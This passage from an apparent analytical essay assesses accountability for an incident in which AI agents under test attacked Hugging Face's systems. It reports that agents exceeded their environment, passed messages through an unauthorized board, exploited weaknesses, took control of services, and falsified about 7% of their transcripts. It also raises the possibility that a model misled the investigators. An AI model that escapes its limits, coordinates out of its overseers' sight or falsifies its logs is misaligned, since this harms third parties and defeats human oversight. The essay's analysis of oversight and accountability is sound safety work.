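OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, two weeks after the on-call staff let the test continue. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

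These signs matter for fault because they changed what OpenAI could foresee. In early May, it might reasonably have claimed that nobody could expect agents to turn a package service into a message board. By 5 July, its staff had seen agents do this and take control of the service. They couldn't have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but under Thompson's standard, foreseeing the kind of failure is enough.

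### Model, management or supplier

OpenAI's technical report attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages from other agents. In its shorter public summary, OpenAI writes that the models communicated through unauthorized channels, exploited weaknesses and gained access to other companies' systems. The summary accurately describes who did what, but it identifies only causal responsibility.

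The technical report connects the models' part in the attack to decisions that people at OpenAI made. In training, some agents earned rewards after getting around the limits of their environment, which made them more likely to do so again. OpenAI designed that training, decided which safeguards to switch off, and ran a test that included impossible tasks.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses more on management and describes OpenAI as having missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, but leaves its handling of such incidents to a separate review.

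OpenAI's report is vague about the most important management failure. It states that the significance of the agents' messages was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July, but doesn't identify who should have told them. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders had described it in June. Thompson criticized the September 11 report for the same kind of omission. OpenAI's plan to centralize its incident response could help if it makes someone responsible for informing leaders.

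The on-call staff who let the test of hacking ability continue on 27 June may well have thought the unusual alert was part of the test. Unless OpenAI had told them what would justify stopping a run, blaming them would make them a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense.

The attack also involved other companies' products. The agents carried it out partly through an application that a customer had built on Modal, a cloud computing company. Willison quotes Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, who said that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was never compromised. OpenAI's report also makes both points. The package service had weaknesses its maker didn't know about, and Hugging Face users had exposed their credentials online.

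All of these were causes, but OpenAI is the accountable party because it had the most control and information. It could have stopped the test on 27 June or 5 July. Modal's customer and the maker of the package service didn't know about the test and couldn't have stopped it.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent in the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. A lack of intent matters for moral blame but doesn't settle whether a company is liable.

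The consultancy Thoughtworks concludes that every agent in use needs one named person in charge, and that accountability can't rest with a committee, a supplier or the model. Naming such a person would have helped only if they had received the reports from May and June and had the power to stop the tests.

### How independent the investigation was

Most of what is public about the incident comes from OpenAI or from data it supplied. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. OpenAI set the period they examined, and the two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate. The investigators could not judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions without disclosing the removal.

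METR had earlier said that a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder, which reports that such an investigation could take weeks or months. Outsiders still have only OpenAI's statements on both questions.

To check whether they had the relevant records, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. From this sample, they estimated that the agents in their roughly 1,300 transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the message board, so the counts of agents and messages are probably about right.

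The transcripts are less certain, because agents had tampered with some of them. About 7% contained a false record of at least one tool call. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different runs or logs, since OpenAI was discussing training. In either case, methods that trace a failure through a log depend on the log being accurate, and these agents had a reason to falsify theirs and a way to do it.

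The investigation itself also relied on multiple agents. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, often with subagents working under them. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Without them, the investigators could not have covered so much material in six days.

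Delegating the reading made the investigation less accurate. The agents made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often missed the most important findings. The investigators think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They checked what they could by hand and remain accountable for the report, though it rests largely on reading done by the agents.

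### From a test to ordinary use

The incident doesn't show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use, such as comparing chair suppliers, because the conditions were very different. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be highly persistent. The agents' task was to attack software, many had no legitimate way to succeed, and some had enough budget to run for days.

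OpenAI also tested what its usual safeguards would have done. The models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. A second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI describes some of these experiments as preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safe.

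Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough for a very large group of agents. A hundredth of the 700 attackers is 7, and a single agent started the main message board. Most of the others joined after finding messages already there, so the number of agents that misbehave without encouragement is a poor guide to how many will misbehave once they can communicate.

The remaining 5% or so of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, but without its usual protections in the test. A firm that uses such a model can't easily measure how persistent it is or what habits it learned in training, but the firm can list every service its agents share and check whether one agent can write something there that another will read. After the attack, OpenAI removed the package service from that research environment and at first blocked all outgoing network traffic. Those measures would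 also have stopped agents from installing packages they legitimately needed.
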